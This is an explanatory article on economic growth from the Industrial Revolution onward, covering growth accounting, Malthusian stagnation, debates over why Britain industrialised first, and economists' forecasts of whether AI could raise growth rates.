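# Economic growth from innovation since the Industrial Revolution, and whether AI could raise it

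## How unusual is modern economic growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. The money spent on a product becomes income for the people who helped make or sell it, so GDP per person also measures average income and is a rough guide to living standards. For most of history, it rose and fell without a lasting trend. Since the Industrial Revolution, the shift to steam power and factories that began in eighteenth-century Britain, it has grown by roughly 1.5 to 2 percent a year in the richest countries. Economists attribute most of that growth to innovation, and they disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make it much faster.

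*From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in economics, charts income in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700. Incomes rose and fell over those four centuries with almost no overall trend, despite important inventions such as the printing press. From the early nineteenth century, incomes in both countries grew by about 1.5 percent a year for two hundred years.

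A growth rate is the percentage by which GDP per person rises in a year. Each year's increase builds on the last, so even small rates produce large gains over time. Dividing 70 by the rate gives the approximate doubling time, the number of years income takes to double. This is about 47 years at 1.5 percent and 35 years at 2 percent. A country that grows at 1.5 percent for two centuries becomes nearly twenty times as rich.

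The break looks even sharper over two thousand years. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for Western Europe and the United States combined, in 1990 dollars. The doubling times in the last column follow from the growth rates.

| Year | GDP per person | Growth per year since the previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
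| 1 | $590 | – | – |
| 1000 | $420 | −0.03% | none |
| 1500 | $780 | 0.12% | about 580 years |
| 1820 | $1,240 | 0.15% | about 460 years |
| 1900 | $3,350 | 1.24% | about 56 years |
| 2006 | $26,200 | 1.94% | about 36 years |

The early figures are rough reconstructions, but only enormous errors could remove the contrast with modern growth. If income in the year 1 had been half of Maddison's estimate, growth from then until 1820 would still have averaged less than 0.1% a year.

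Modern growth has also been steady. In the United States, which economists often treat as a stand-in for the most advanced economies, GDP per person grew about 2 percent a year between 1870 and 2014, from about $3,000 to more than $50,000 (in 2009 dollars). The Great Depression cut it by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 it had passed its previous peak. Computers did not change the pace much either. According to the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. However, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of extra US growth in the late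 1990s. On Jones's figures, growth per person then fell from 2.55 percent a year in 1995–2001 to 1.72 percent in 2001–2007.

Some countries have grown much faster than this, at 10 percent a year or more. Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI calls these episodes "catch-up growth" in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, because a poorer country can adopt machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. The leading economies have nobody to copy, so these cases are weak evidence of how fast the leaders could grow.

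Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the past 150 years of steady growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, warns that near-constant growth is "not a fact of nature". It describes particular countries in a particular period, and growth has already accelerated once. Still, at any time since 1870, it would have been a good prediction that the next big technology would leave US growth near 2 percent. To judge whether AI is different, it helps to know what has produced that 2 percent.

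### Why more machines are not enough

In the 1950s, the American economist Robert Solow showed why adding capital cannot keep growth going by itself. Capital means produced things used in production, such as machines, buildings and computer chips. People save part of their income and turn it into equipment, and better-equipped workers produce more.

Imagine a workshop where ten tailors with ten sewing machines make 1,000 coats a year. Suppose that its output follows a standard textbook formula:

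Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the quality of the methods in use. The exponent α sets how much capital matters, and textbooks commonly set it to one third. Doubling both the tailors and the machines doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling only the machines raises it by just 26 percent.

The first ten extra machines add about 260 coats a year, or 26 each. The next twenty add about 16 each, and the forty after that about 10 each. By then the workshop has eighty machines, eight times as many as at the start, but only twice the output, because it still has only ten tailors to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

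Machines also wear out. Suppose a machine costs 100 coats, the workshop spends a fifth of its output on new machines, and a tenth of its machines fail every year. At first it buys two machines a year and loses one. As the stock grows, losses rise in proportion to the number of machines, but output and the budget for new machines rise more slowly. At about 28 machines and 1,414 coats a year, the workshop loses as many machines as it buys, and growth stops. With a higher saving rate, growth would still stop, but at a higher level of output.

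Now one of the tailors finds a better way to cut cloth, which raises output by 10 percent with the same people and machines. The larger output pays for more machines than the workshop loses, so the stock grows again. When it settles, output is about 15 percent above the old ceiling, with 10 percent coming directly from the new method and the rest from the added machines. Growth then stops again, so lasting growth needs a stream of improvements.

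In the formula, A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they measure the growth of output, subtract the parts they can attribute to more capital and more or better-trained labour, and call the remainder TFP growth. NBER's *Robert M. Solow Won 1987 Nobel Prize for Analyzing Economic Growth* reports that Solow attributed roughly 80 percent of US growth to technology, education and skills, rather than to a larger population and more capital. Jones got the same percentage using later data and a narrower definition. Between 1948 and 2013, output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5 percent a year. TFP accounted for 2.0 percentage points of this, and changes in the workforce, such as more schooling, for 0.3. Capital contributed only 0.1, partly because Jones attributes to TFP the equipment that better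 technology makes it possible to buy, like the tailors' extra machines.

TFP is measured as a leftover, so it includes more than the effect of inventions. If workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, TFP rises even without any new ideas. Jones repeats an old description of TFP as the "measure of our ignorance" and notes that the slowdown in US growth after 1973 was entirely a slowdown in TFP, with no agreed cause. There is good support for interpreting these numbers as growth driven by innovation, but the accounting alone cannot prove it.

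TFP estimates also leave it unclear when growth began. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, because these are among the best-recorded series for the period. They found no productivity growth before 1600, then about 2 percent per decade until 1800, and about 5 percent per decade (half a percent a year) from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth of output in the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land in production. One reconstruction of English GDP per person instead shows slow growth from 1270 onwards, while Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Growth seems more likely to have started slowly around 1600 than suddenly around 1800, though all these early rates are low by modern standards.

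Solow's argument that returns to capital diminish depends on machines needing people to work with them. If AI allowed machines to replace the tailors as well, the workshop could expand just by building more machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that such an economy could keep growing through saving alone, but its labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, would fall towards zero. The labour share is about 60 percent in the United States. It has stayed roughly constant in industrial countries over the past two centuries, which suggests that machines have mostly needed workers so far.

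### What different growth rates mean

Growth rates are hard to picture, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that implies.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
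| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 years | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

At 2 percent annual growth, people become about 35 percent richer in 15 years. Making them twice as rich in that time would seem a great success, and it requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, people would become seventeen times as rich in a little over 18 years, an increase that took the United States from 1870 to 2014.

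These figures apply only if the new rate starts immediately. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires growth of about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten years, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25 percent a year.

Current forecasts span almost the whole table. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years, with Epoch AI, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once certain conditions are met. Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and call rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent. An economy growing 5 percent a year would be about four times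 today's size after 30 years, compared with about 66 times at 15 percent.

### Two meanings of "explosive growth"

Writers on AI use "explosive growth" in two senses, the first of which is a very high growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make growth about ten times faster, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, sets the threshold at 30 percent a year. A report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving also uses 30 percent, applied to world output, which would then double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Ten times today's rate is about 30 percent for total output, whose growth includes population growth, and about 20 percent for output per person in a country like the United States.

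The second meaning of "explosive" is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level of income instead of staying constant, as it does in exponential growth. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 2 percent a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to income. Income first doubles after 25 years, then again after twelve and a half, then after just over six. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years, at which point income in the equation becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this point a singularity. No real economy can reach it, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then. Trammell and Korinek use "explosive" in this second sense when they discuss automated research.

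Growth can meet one definition of "explosive" without meeting the other. An economy whose growth rate jumped to 30 percent and stayed there would meet the first but not the second. The hyperbolic economy in the example is growing at only 4 percent after 25 years and does not reach 20 percent until year 45, so evidence that growth will accelerate is not yet evidence that it will reach 30 percent within any particular decade. It is clearer to keep "explosive" for the tenfold rate and "hyperbolic" for the rising one.

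### From innovation to minds to machines

The main argument that AI could have a large effect on growth has three steps: growth comes from innovation, innovation comes from minds, and AI could supply the equivalent of more minds. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) includes all three.

Diminishing returns to capital and the size of TFP growth support the first step, and so does the fact that ideas are non-rival. Any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but all of them can use copies of a single spreadsheet program. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas and on the number of machines per worker.

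The second step is that people find new ideas, and more people looking will find more of them. How many more is harder to determine, because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If this step holds, the number of people available for research limits how fast an advanced economy can grow.

The third step would lift that limit. Epoch AI argues that labour is probably the only major input an economy cannot readily scale up as it gets richer. Higher income pays for more machines within a few years, but it does not produce more researchers in the same way. If computers could do the research, higher income would buy more research, which would raise income again. Jones is more cautious. He argues that machines that replace people in finding ideas make faster growth possible, but not certain.

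Someone can accept all three steps and still doubt the size of the result. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Their doubts are about the rest of the economy: how quickly firms can automate, whether people will keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap, and who will buy the extra output.

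## Why did growth fade before the Industrial Revolution?

People made important inventions long before the eighteenth century, and some of these inventions made whole regions richer, but the gains rarely lasted. The standard explanation comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to a larger population, which brings incomes back down.

Suppose farmers get a better plough. The harvest grows, so income per person rises. People who eat better marry earlier and lose fewer children to disease, so the population grows. But the amount of land doesn't, so each family ends up with a smaller or poorer plot, and income per person falls. This continues until births only just match deaths and the population stops growing. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* compares this to a herd of antelopes that multiplies until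 it has filled the plain. Adding people to fixed land causes the same problem as adding machines for a fixed number of tailors.

A village makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose its harvest equals the level of its technology times the square root of its population:

Y = A × √N

At first A is 100 and the village has 100 people, so it harvests 1,000 sacks of grain, or 10 each. Then A doubles to 200.

| Stage | Population | Harvest (sacks) | Sacks per person |
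|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Just after it | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Population has doubled | 200 | 2,828 | 14.1 |
| Population has stopped growing | 400 | 4,000 | 10 |

Income per person is A divided by √N, so the population has to quadruple to cancel a doubling of A. The village ends up with four times as many people, each as poor as before.

The village returns to whatever income keeps births and deaths in balance, and that income can be well above starvation. It depends on things like hygiene, violence and how many people marry. Anything that raises the death rate at a given income leaves the village with fewer but richer people.

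### The Black Death

If Malthus was right, a disaster that kills many people should make the survivors better off. Plague reached England in 1348. According to *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025), it killed a third of the population within three years, and within a century the population had fallen by more than half.

Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) moved in the opposite direction to population. Bouscasse and colleagues report that the real wages of unskilled building workers rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. The population then recovered, and real wages fell from 1450 to 1600. By 1630, both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. It is fairly clear that population changes drove wages, because the plague reduced England's population and low wages did not cause the plague.

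Something similar happened in China. About a quarter of the population died in the seventeenth-century civil war in which the Qing dynasty replaced the Ming. Broadberry and Zhai find that income per person rose sharply in the Yangzi Delta, the country's richest region, then declined for a long time as the population recovered faster than farmland expanded.

### Two bursts of growth

In the eleventh century, China under the Northern Song dynasty had the highest living standards in the world, according to *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2017). Its ironworkers smelted with coke centuries before British ironmasters did. Farmers had seed drills and better harrows, and a fast-ripening variety of rice allowed the south to feed many more people. The population grew by 0.87 percent a year between 980 and 1120, more than tripling over the period.

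This is close to what happened in the imaginary village. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that Chinese productivity rose over those 140 years, but the population grew faster than farmland and other inputs, so income per person slowly fell even as technology improved. The population then fell during the Mongol period, and productivity mostly declined under the Ming and Qing dynasties that followed.

Malthus's argument does not explain the end of the Dutch burst well, because growth stalled but incomes did not sink back to where they had started. Between the 1540s and the 1620s, the Netherlands overtook Italy as the richest country in Europe, mainly through higher productivity. Dutch fishermen used ships on which the crew could gut, salt and barrel herring at sea. Shipbuilders designed a cargo ship with a tube-like hull that held more goods, and windmills pumped water out of the fields. From the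 middle of the seventeenth century, British and French trade policies hurt Dutch commerce, and by 1780 Britain and France each had a larger merchant fleet than the Netherlands. Wars and annexation by Napoleon's France did further damage.

Another, more general problem with the argument is that population responded very slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income in England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 115 to 356 years to recover half of its losses. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* notes that earlier studies of pre-industrial Europe also found responses too weak to stop wages from growing when technology improved.

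Population's slow response to higher wages helps explain how golden ages could last for centuries, and it means steady progress could have stayed ahead of population growth. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, productivity growth of just 3 percent per decade would eventually have doubled English wages and kept them there, and 6 percent would have quadrupled them. Malthus's mechanism therefore explains why the gains from a single improvement fade, but centuries of stagnation also required improvements to be rare or very small.

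### Separating productivity from population

To find out whether they were, economists need to separate changes in productivity from the effects of the plague. English workers earned far more in 1440 than in 1300, but not necessarily because they had better methods, since the plague had also left more land for each worker.

Bouscasse and colleagues, in the version of their study published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, deal with this by working out how much wages should change when only the population changes. In its simplest form, their equation is:

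log(wage) = constant + log(productivity) − α × log(population)

Here α measures how strongly a larger workforce pushes wages down. They estimate it by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all of the change between those decades. They skip the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. They estimate α at 0.70, so a 10 percent larger workforce lowers wages by about 7 percent.

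With that number, they can calculate productivity for every decade. If the population grows by 10 percent and wages fall by 7 percent, productivity has not changed. If wages hold steady instead, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent. Their full model adds capital and the response of population to income. When they estimate α from all six centuries of data instead of the Black Death alone, the results are very similar.

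They estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600 (with a 95 percent range of −1 to 1 percent per decade), then grew by 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 (1 to 4 percent) and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860 (3 to 8 percent). Growth of 2 percent per decade adds up to nearly 50 percent over two centuries.

The starting date of 1600 is uncertain. In the simple version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59 percent, rising to 73 percent for before 1680. There is therefore about a one-in-four chance that it began later, perhaps after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and which some historians regard as the trigger for growth. The fuller versions of the model also favour 1600.

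The method assumes that wages reflect what an extra worker adds to output. If English employers gradually lost the power to underpay people, wages would have risen and the model would have counted the rise as productivity growth. According to the paper, this error should be small because any such change was probably slow. Like other TFP estimates, these include more than the effects of inventions. They also include the effects of trade, better institutions and colonial exploitation.

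### When land mattered less

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Under the old pattern, wages should have collapsed, but they rose. One possible explanation is extremely fast productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that if land stayed as important as before, productivity must have grown by 16 percent per decade after 1800.

Their preferred explanation is that land became less important. Before steam power, most energy came from animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land for food, fodder or forest. Coal needs very little land, and its share of the energy used in England and Wales rose from about a tenth in 1560 to more than nine tenths in 1850, when total energy use was over ten times its 1700 level.

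Rents suggest that land became less important to production in England after 1760. The amounts of labour and capital grew enormously, but land rents rose only modestly. If land had remained as essential as before, landowners could have charged much more for it. This implies that the exponent on land in the production formula, which measures how much output depends on land, fell from an estimated 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860. On these estimates, doubling the population would have cut wages by about 38 percent before 1760, but by only about 27 percent a century later.

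With this change in the model, productivity growth of 5 percent per decade, rather than 16 percent, is enough to explain the rise in wages. Land's declining importance also weakened the Malthusian trap. Even if families had kept responding to higher incomes as they had in the past, productivity growth of 6 percent per decade would eventually have made wages 18 times as high given land's importance in 1860, compared with four times given its importance before the Industrial Revolution.

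The paper acknowledges that whether this counts as productivity growth depends partly on how a model classifies it. A simple model counts the move from firewood to coal as higher productivity, while the paper's model counts it as a change in the structure of the economy. The steam engine was an innovation either way, so the 5 percent figure leaves out a large part of what innovation did for England in those decades.

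The choice matters a great deal for the results, and the authors' own earlier drafts show how much.

| Version | Growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade in the Industrial Revolution | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% | 18% | 440% higher |
| November 2022 | 3% | 4% | – |
| March 2023 | 3% | 6% | 130% higher |
| Published 2025 | 2% | 5% | 95% higher |

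The faster period begins around 1810 in the first and last versions and in the 1760s or 1770s in the other two. In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues kept land's importance constant and concluded that the Industrial Revolution brought a dramatic acceleration in productivity. By March 2023, they were attributing much of the faster output growth to land instead. In every version, growth is zero before 1600 and starts around then, so those findings deserve more confidence than any of the later rates.

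### What the GDP reconstructions add

Other researchers have tried to reconstruct English GDP directly. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) surveys this work and finds two early episodes of rising income per person, in the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, both while the population was falling. Researchers make the estimates for England by adding up production. For farming, they multiply the area under each crop by its yield, using manorial accounts, inventories of dead farmers' property and, later, farm account books.

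In this series, GDP per person grew by 0.76 percent a year from the 1350s to the 1400s, then stayed roughly level until about 1650. It grew by 0.82 percent a year in the second half of the seventeenth century and more slowly after 1700, but this time it kept growing while the population grew.

The economic historian Gregory Clark added up incomes instead of production, and his series shows little long-term growth between 1250 and 1850. Broadberry traces the disagreement mainly to the number of days people worked. Most surviving records give daily wages, and Clark assumed the working year stayed the same length. If a labourer's daily wage falls by a fifth but he works a quarter more days, his yearly income is unchanged, but Clark's method would show a fall. More recent estimates based on annual contracts support Broadberry's view that the working year grew much longer after the plague era,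 though some earlier research found only modest changes.

Longer hours can also raise GDP per person without better technology. Accounting for them raises Bouscasse and colleagues' estimated growth rates by about one percentage point per decade, because the extra work should have lowered daily wages more than it did. They also found that an error in Clark's best-known productivity series had created a false drop of about 22 percent between the 1540s and 1550s. Clark later corrected the error, but his series still shows far less growth than theirs.

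Broadberry and Zhai calculate TFP from British GDP in the standard way, with education and farmland as additional inputs. They find some productivity growth just after the Black Death, followed by two centuries of slight decline. From the 1640s, productivity grew by about 5 percent per decade until the 1690s, and then by 3 to 4 percent per decade until the 1860s, with no great jump during the Industrial Revolution. They give land a weight of 20 percent, falling to 10 percent from the 1830s, far below the 54 and 29 percent in the other study. Both studies still find that lasting productivity growth began in the seventeenth century, more than a hundred years before factories and steam power spread.

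## Why did growth last after the Industrial Revolution?

English productivity had been growing for more than a century before the first cotton mills opened, but so slowly that the growth could still have faded, as earlier bursts had in China and the Netherlands. Instead it sped up and spread to other countries. A full explanation has to cover both why Britain industrialised first and why growth then continued. For example, high wages might explain why a Lancashire weaver built a spinning machine in the 1760s, but not why engineers were still finding better machines in 1900.

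In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr similarly separates the question of why Britain led from the question of why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did. He calls the Industrial Revolution a European phenomenon because many of its inventions, including the steam engine, combined British and Continental ingenuity. Comparing Britain with France may show why Britain led, but growth lasted in both countries, so the reasons it lasted must be broader.

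### Did high wages make machines pay?

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain led the Industrial Revolution because its wages were unusually high and its coal and capital unusually cheap. Employers buy a labour-saving machine only if the wages it saves cover its price. Where labour is cheap, they keep using workers instead, so inventors have little reason to spend years developing such a machine.

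*The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) tests this with the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that the weaver James Hargreaves built in Lancashire in the mid-1760s. A typical household jenny turned 24 spindles, compared with one on a spinning wheel. It cost about 70 shillings, while a wheel rarely cost more than one shilling.

Most early buyers were women who spun at home and whom merchants paid by the amount of yarn. Allen assumes that such a woman spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled her output per hour. She could then make the same yarn in 33 days and save 67. He also assumes that the jenny lasted ten years and that yearly maintenance cost a tenth of its price. The return on buying one is the interest rate r at which ten years of savings exactly repay the price:

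J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1 to 10

Here J is the price of the jenny, w is the daily wage, ΔL is the number of days saved each year and m is the yearly maintenance cost.

A jenny cost an English spinner about 134 days' wages and a French spinner about 311. In England, a jenny cost 840 pence and a spinner earned 6.25 pence a day. The 67 days of work it saved each year were worth about 417 pence, or 333 after maintenance, for a return of 38 percent. In France, a jenny cost 2,800 sous and a spinner earned 9 sous a day. The yearly saving after maintenance was about 320 sous, for a return of 2.5 percent. Since other investments paid around 15 percent, the jenny was worth buying only in England. Allen's estimate for India is −5.2 percent, but the price data behind it are much weaker.

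Adoption of the jenny fits these figures. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-aided factories. French officials had obtained a jenny in 1771 and encouraged its use.

In *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) point out a weakness in Allen's calculation, which assumes that a spinner buys an expensive machine and then uses it only 33 days a year. They recalculated the return for a spinner who keeps working 100 days a year and sells three times as much yarn.

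| What the spinner does with her jenny | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same yarn in a third of the time | 38% | 2.5% |
| Works as long as before and makes three times the yarn | 138.8% | 53.5% |

On the second assumption, the jenny is easily profitable in both countries, so French spinners' lack of interest is again unexplained. Allen (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny*, replied that the return was still much higher in England. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, conceded that the second assumption is more realistic. He said that in a revised model the jenny is still profitable in England but not in France, because the model includes the carding and reeling that had to be done for every pound of yarn.

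Other critics doubt that English spinners earned high wages. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 records of hand spinners' earnings. Allen had assumed that a full-time spinner made a pound of yarn a day, but most spinners in these records made less than half that. They earned barely enough to live on, and their pay did not rise sharply in the mid-eighteenth century, just before the inventions.

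Allen answers that many of these women worked part-time, and that some of the records come from charities and spinning schools, whose workers were unusually slow. As a check, he uses an 1899 US government survey, which found that spinning a pound of cotton by hand took 1.15 days. Humphries and Schneider respond in *Losing the Thread* with 1,500 further observations. They also make an argument that does not depend on working hours: merchants paid by the pound, so a merchant considering mechanising would have looked at the price per pound, and that price did not rise in a way that could explain the spinning jenny.

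Their evidence is strong against the idea that rising wages prompted the invention, but weaker against Allen's comparison with France, because English wages could have been low and French wages lower still. Testing that comparison would require records of what merchants paid French spinners, and Allen's French wage comes from a traveller's report. For now, the jenny is weak evidence for the high-wage theory. *The Last Crusade Fighting for the Holy Land of Industrialism*, an essay on the Progress Forum, repeats Mokyr's more general objection that only 3.7 percent of British patentees gave saving labour as their aim. But others may have had that aim and not stated it, because crowds were smashing machines at the time.

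### Mechanics in the English counties

Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to its many artisans who could turn a design into a working machine. The Nobel Prize background paper contrasts them with Leonardo da Vinci, whose helicopter was never built.

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) describes how much the steam engine owed to such people. Thomas Newcomen could not get his engine to pump water from mines until about 1712, when metalworkers near Birmingham helped him make the valves. James Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. His progress stalled until 1774, when he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham. The ironmaster John Wilkinson then supplied accurately made cylinders.

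Stories like these cannot show how much skill mattered relative to wages, coal or schooling, so Kelly and colleagues compared England's 41 counties. They measured industrialisation by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831, and wages by the pay of farm labourers in the 1760s.

Mechanical skill was harder to measure, because no eighteenth-century census recorded occupations. The paper instead used the 1851 census to calculate the share of men in their sixties from each county who were mechanics or toolmakers. Most men of that age had become apprentices in the 1790s. The paper counted them by county of birth, so that a mechanic who had moved to Lancashire for work did not make Lancashire look more skilled.

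Textiles grew most in counties with many mechanics and low wages. A county with 10 percent more mechanics than an otherwise similar one had a textile share about 21 percent larger, while a county with 10 percent higher wages had a share about 44 percent smaller. Skills, wages and access to markets together account for about 70 percent of the variation between counties. Adding distance to coal, water power, literacy, population density and the numbers of banks, lawyers and booksellers raises that by only about one percentage point.

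For example, Gloucestershire dominated English wool in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and its industry failed to mechanise. By 1851, West Yorkshire's factories had taken over. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 percent in the industrialising counties and by 15 to 25 percent in the agricultural ones. Prices rose by about half, so northern workers became better off while many southern workers became poorer.

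Kelly and colleagues explain the role of low wages through trade. As canals and better roads cut transport costs, counties with poor soil bought food from elsewhere and specialised in manufacturing. Where that meant metalwork or watchmaking, workers learned skills they could later use on textile machines. As a check, the researchers looked at trades in which technology was barely changing, such as shoemaking and woodworking. Mechanical skill did not predict where those trades were located, as one would expect if it mattered mainly for new machinery.

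The result about wages counts against Allen's theory but doesn't refute it, because the theory compares England with other countries and the study compares places within England. Kelly and colleagues also argue that English labourers earned more than French ones but produced more, so their labour was not really more expensive. Highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper to hire in England, and some moved to France for the better pay.

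Timing is a more serious problem. The men in the census trained in the 1790s, some thirty years after Hargreaves built his jenny, so the mills may have led men to become mechanics. To address this, the study uses the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, on the grounds that fees were lower where there were many skilled masters. With these fees as a proxy for skill, the estimated effect of skill rises from about 2.1 to 3.2, but the new estimate is much less precise.

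*The Last Crusade* argues that this does not solve the problem, because early industry or trade could also explain why a county had many masters. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue that Atlantic commerce, including the slave trade, came first and created the demand for artisans around ports such as Liverpool. However, van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that watermills and the skilled wrights who built them already influenced where English industry was located in the late thirteenth century. Mechanical skill is therefore unlikely to have simply followed the factories.

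The study is good evidence about where industry grew in England, but only indirect evidence about why England was ahead of France, because it doesn't include a count of French mechanics.

### Parliament and property rights

Other explanations are political. In 1989, the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made property safer. People have more reason to invest when they trust the state not to seize their gains. Earlier kings had raised money through forced loans and did not always repay on time. After 1688, the Crown depended on Parliament for taxes, and many members of Parliament represented the people who lent to the government. The main evidence is that the state could soon borrow far more than before, and at lower interest rates.

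In 2005, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Atlantic trade led some countries to limit royal power by enriching merchants, who used their wealth to demand secure property rights. In their account, merchants succeeded where kings were already fairly weak, as in England and the Netherlands, but not in Spain, where the Crown controlled the trade. As evidence, they showed that cities and incomes grew fastest in the Atlantic trading countries, especially those with weaker monarchs.

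English productivity was probably growing well before 1688 and did not speed up noticeably in the century afterwards, so it is hard to argue that the events of that year started growth. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that economic change came before the political reforms of the seventeenth century, and it may even have helped to cause them. That fits the idea that trade strengthened the merchants, but it means the reforms themselves explain less of the growth.

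The test is not decisive because the starting date is uncertain. Secure property rights could also have kept growth going without starting it, by protecting the investors who paid for mills and canals.

Hargreaves had little protection, though. As Allen recounts, neighbours broke into his house and destroyed his jenny, and a mob later attacked the workshop he had moved to. He took out a patent, but his attorney advised him that he would lose in court because he had already sold some jennies. In the county study, counties with more lawyers per head in 1730 did not industrialise more. This is further evidence against the political theories, but it is weak because every county had the same Parliament and largely the same laws.

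### Coal and colonies

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz explained Britain's lead mainly by geography and empire. He argued that the richest part of China was about as well off as England until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. In his account, Britain escaped this shortage because it had colonies in the Americas and coal close to its industries. Coal replaced firewood, and plantations that relied on enslaved workers supplied cotton and sugar. By his calculation, replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken more land than all of Britain's fields and pastures.

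The falling importance of land in English production after 1760 fits this account well, but the early cotton mills fit less well because most did not run on coal. Kelly and colleagues cite estimates that water supplied about 70 percent of Britain's industrial power in 1800 and coal about 20 percent, and that coal overtook water only around 1830. Water power cost about a quarter as much to install as steam, and early steam engines ran too unevenly for spinning.

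Coal mattered earlier as a source of heat. Smiths used it in their forges from the Middle Ages, and brass, glass and steel makers later used it in their furnaces. Lancashire's watch industry grew up near a seam of low-sulphur coal that suited brass. In the county comparison, heavy metalworking clustered near coal, especially in the West Midlands. Kelly and colleagues conclude that coal helped the textile industry mainly by giving England generations of metalworkers. But coal may have been too cheap across most of Britain for a comparison of counties to reveal its full importance. It would be better to compare British fuel costs with those of a French ironmaster, but the study does not include French costs.

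Spain and Portugal also had large American empires, so colonies alone did not produce an industrial revolution. Coal and colonies also can't easily explain why growth continued. They worked like a large addition to England's farmland, which population growth would eventually have used up unless methods kept improving.

### Why population did not absorb the gains

Growth could last only if people kept finding improvements and the population did not grow fast enough to cancel the gains. In 2000, the economists Oded Galor and David Weil addressed the second condition with a single model of the long stagnation, the Industrial Revolution and modern growth. Galor calls this approach unified growth theory.

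In the model, a larger population produces more new ideas, so technology improves slowly at first and then faster. Educated people adapt better to changing technology, so faster progress makes schooling more valuable. Parents have limited time and money, which they can spend on more children or on more education for each child. At first, rising incomes let them do both, and the population grows quickly. As schooling becomes more valuable, parents have fewer children and educate them for longer. Those children grow up to improve technology further, which raises the value of schooling again.

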